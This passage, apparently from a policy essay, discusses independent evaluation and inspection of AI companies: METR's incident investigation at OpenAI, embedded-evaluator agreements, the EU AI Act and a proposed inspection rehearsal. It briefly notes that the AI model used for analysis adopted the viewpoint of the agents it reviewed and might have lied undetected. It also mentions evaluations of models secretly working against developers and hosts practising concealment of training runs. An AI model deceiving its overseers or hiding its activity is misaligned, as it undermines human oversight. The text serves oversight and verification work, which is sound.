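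The investigators interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed to its own researchers too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models in such cases and analyse their training data.

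### The host's instrument and the host's red pen

Many of the records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

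This is a harder version of the authentication problem. An information barrier is simple enough that inspectors can take a spare one apart, but nobody can usefully do that with a large AI model. The investigators could have asked for a rival company's model, but OpenAI would then have had to send its secrets to a competitor's machines. The investigators did check some results by hand, and they tested their reconstruction of the timeline against exact times that OpenAI gave them for 20 actions.

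OpenAI also controlled the instrument's speed. By the third visit, the company had raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, which helped them greatly. A less willing host could keep the limit low so that time ran out, much as it did under the 75-minute cap in 2010.

As in Norway, the host sent the investigators' notes out of the building. The investigators began a draft on the premises, and OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts the next morning. After leaving, they could not consult the records again, and the published text has several footnotes about details they were unable to confirm.

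OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access, and the two sides agreed on wording to mark what was missing. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR had used a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

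A statement like this would have improved the warhead exercises, where a reader could not tell which gaps mattered. But readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

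In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with access close to an employee's.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication and feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The proposals under discussion included having company employees escort evaluators and watch them work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

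Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

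OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on "what each evaluation needs".

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
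| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with selected models and data |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
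| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic gives METR general access and lists the exceptions, which was the Norwegian hosts' rule for the 2008 visit. OpenAI lists what each team may see for an agreed task, which is closer to what the Norwegian head of security wanted instead. An evaluator under OpenAI's terms has to know what to ask for before it starts. The investigators in August needed three visits to learn what to ask for.

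The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, they may talk only to certain people, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The last gap is the most serious if these arrangements are seen as a model for inspections, because checking compliance is an inspector's main job.

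Interviews are another weak point. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which shows readers where the gap is. Interviews also depend on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, their former colleagues have reason to be more careful. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews, which the Norwegian hosts did not offer.

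Evaluators chosen by the company they assess may also lack independence from it. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

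### Invitation, law and treaty

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The office arrangements are similar, but a bank does not choose its regulator and cannot ask it to leave.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not change that. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it does not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or to whom they would report. OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore cite the work of an evaluator it selected, on a question it helped to write, as evidence that it has kept its pledge.

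Domestic law can go further. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce this by requesting access to a model, including the source code, and fining a company that refuses. These powers let the inspectors, rather than the host, decide who visits and what they ask, but they still concern a regulator and a company that wants to sell in its market.

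An evaluator that leaks a company's secrets can lose its contract and end up in court, but a rival government would benefit from whatever its inspectors learned, and the host could not usefully sue it. Employee-like access is therefore a poor model for inspections between the United States and China. Their governments have agreed to a dialogue on AI, but that does not in itself give anyone access to a data centre. The random test of completeness and the public statement about redactions would transfer much better to inspections between states, because neither requires the host to trust the visitors' discretion.

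### Proposals for trial inspections

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases:

1. Government institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at a series of summits.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and then with trials of remote checks.
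5. Auditors carry out trial inspections of data centres to confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features built into the chips.

As an incentive, only countries that accepted the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades, but is encouraged that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He also recognises the secrecy problem, and calls for pilot projects to find procedures that do not accidentally reveal information.

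That last recommendation fits badly with leaving trial inspections until phase five. The British and Norwegian teams had no treaty to enforce when they started, and they discovered problems that would have caused more trouble if found later, such as seals that peeled and the word "facility" having two meanings. A trial in a borrowed building could start during the first phase. It could also cover more than the tampering check, which is one of the easier parts of an inspection because the evidence is physical.

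Planners would have to decide who plays the inspectors. For an Alva Myrdal Centre research sprint, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements in *Who Watches?*. In agreements between two parties, one party inspected the other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among many states, parties inspected each other under 53 per cent of mechanisms, and an international body inspected under the rest. International bodies accounted for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms but carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections. They tended to have access to wider areas, while inspectors sent by the other party looked more deeply at particular items.

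Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee AI companies at first and that an international inspectorate be prepared for later. Their data support the first step only indirectly, because they describe states inspecting each other. But the pattern suggests that a US–Chinese agreement would probably use American and Chinese officials as inspectors. In that case, the experience METR and Apollo are gaining would help only if those officials learned from it. The finding on challenge inspections rests on only 13 cases, and negotiators may have assigned those inspections to international bodies for reasons that do not apply to AI.

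### An illustrative exercise

This hypothetical exercise follows the UK–Norway pattern. Two real countries take part, one with leading AI developers and one without. They invent two states, Carrow and Estmere, and a treaty that limits any training run to 10²² calculations. Carrow, the host, declares that it is training a small model on public data to translate weather reports. It uses 64 chips in a university building unconnected to any AI company. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the site could reach the limit in about 43 hours, so the host would have time to break the treaty during a one-week visit.

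1. The country without AI developers plays the host first. Players who know real companies' secrets are then the visitors, and have none of their own to guard.
2. The planners give the host ten invented secrets, such as a customer's name, a training setting and the guards' timetable.
3. On a familiarisation visit, the teams negotiate access. They must sign a floor plan, a list of defined terms and a table showing who operates each instrument.
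4. Before each monitoring visit, an independent observer hands the host a sealed card. It tells the host to be honest or to cheat in a particular way, for instance by training a second model, removing a server or falsifying part of the training record.
5. Two inspection teams of similar experience make one monitoring visit each. The host volunteers help to one team and answers only direct questions from the other. The building, the chips and the written procedures stay the same.
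6. After each visit the inspectors write down their conclusion and everything they learned about the site. The observer counts how many of the ten secrets appear.
7. The countries swap roles and repeat the exercise with new secrets and new cards.
8. The observer, who takes no money from either government, publishes a report. Each host may redact it, and the observer states whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

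Keeping the site and procedures constant would make the effect of cooperation easier to see than in 2008 and 2010, when the planners changed nearly everything at once. The invented secrets would let the organisers measure what the inspection leaked, as was done in the 1967 American test but not in the British and Norwegian exercises. Four monitoring visits are far too few to show how often the checks work, so the exercise would be more useful for finding procedures that fail outright.

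### The case against a rehearsal

The players might reveal sensitive information even though the weather model would not. Security staff from a real AI company would show a foreign team what they search for, what they cover first and which questions make them nervous. Planners could use hosts who have never worked for such a company, but the exercise would then lack realism, as the Norwegian exercises did. That trade-off seems acceptable between allies. In an exercise between the United States and China, each side would have to assume that the other's intelligence officers were studying its behaviour, and even the choice of invented secrets might hint at the real ones.

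The exercise would also give hosts practice at hiding a training run. They would get better at it, as the staff who doctored laboratory results in 1967 did, and a full public report would spread their methods. The planners could withhold the details of any trick that worked until someone had found a way to counter it. The observer would then have to keep secrets for the governments it was there to judge, so the two sides would need to agree on a date for releasing them.

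A rehearsal can end up replacing the access it was meant to prepare for. thezvi suspects this is happening with OpenAI's pilots, though he hopes they will lead to fuller access. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Governments could likewise treat a successful week of exercises in a university building as enough. The warhead work gives some grounds for this worry, because eighteen years after the first visit in Norway the nuclear-armed states had no treaty in force that would use the procedures. The exercises did not cause that, and abandoning them would not have produced a treaty. But countries planning an AI rehearsal could commit beforehand to making a decision by a set date, such as whether to open one declared data centre to inspectors.
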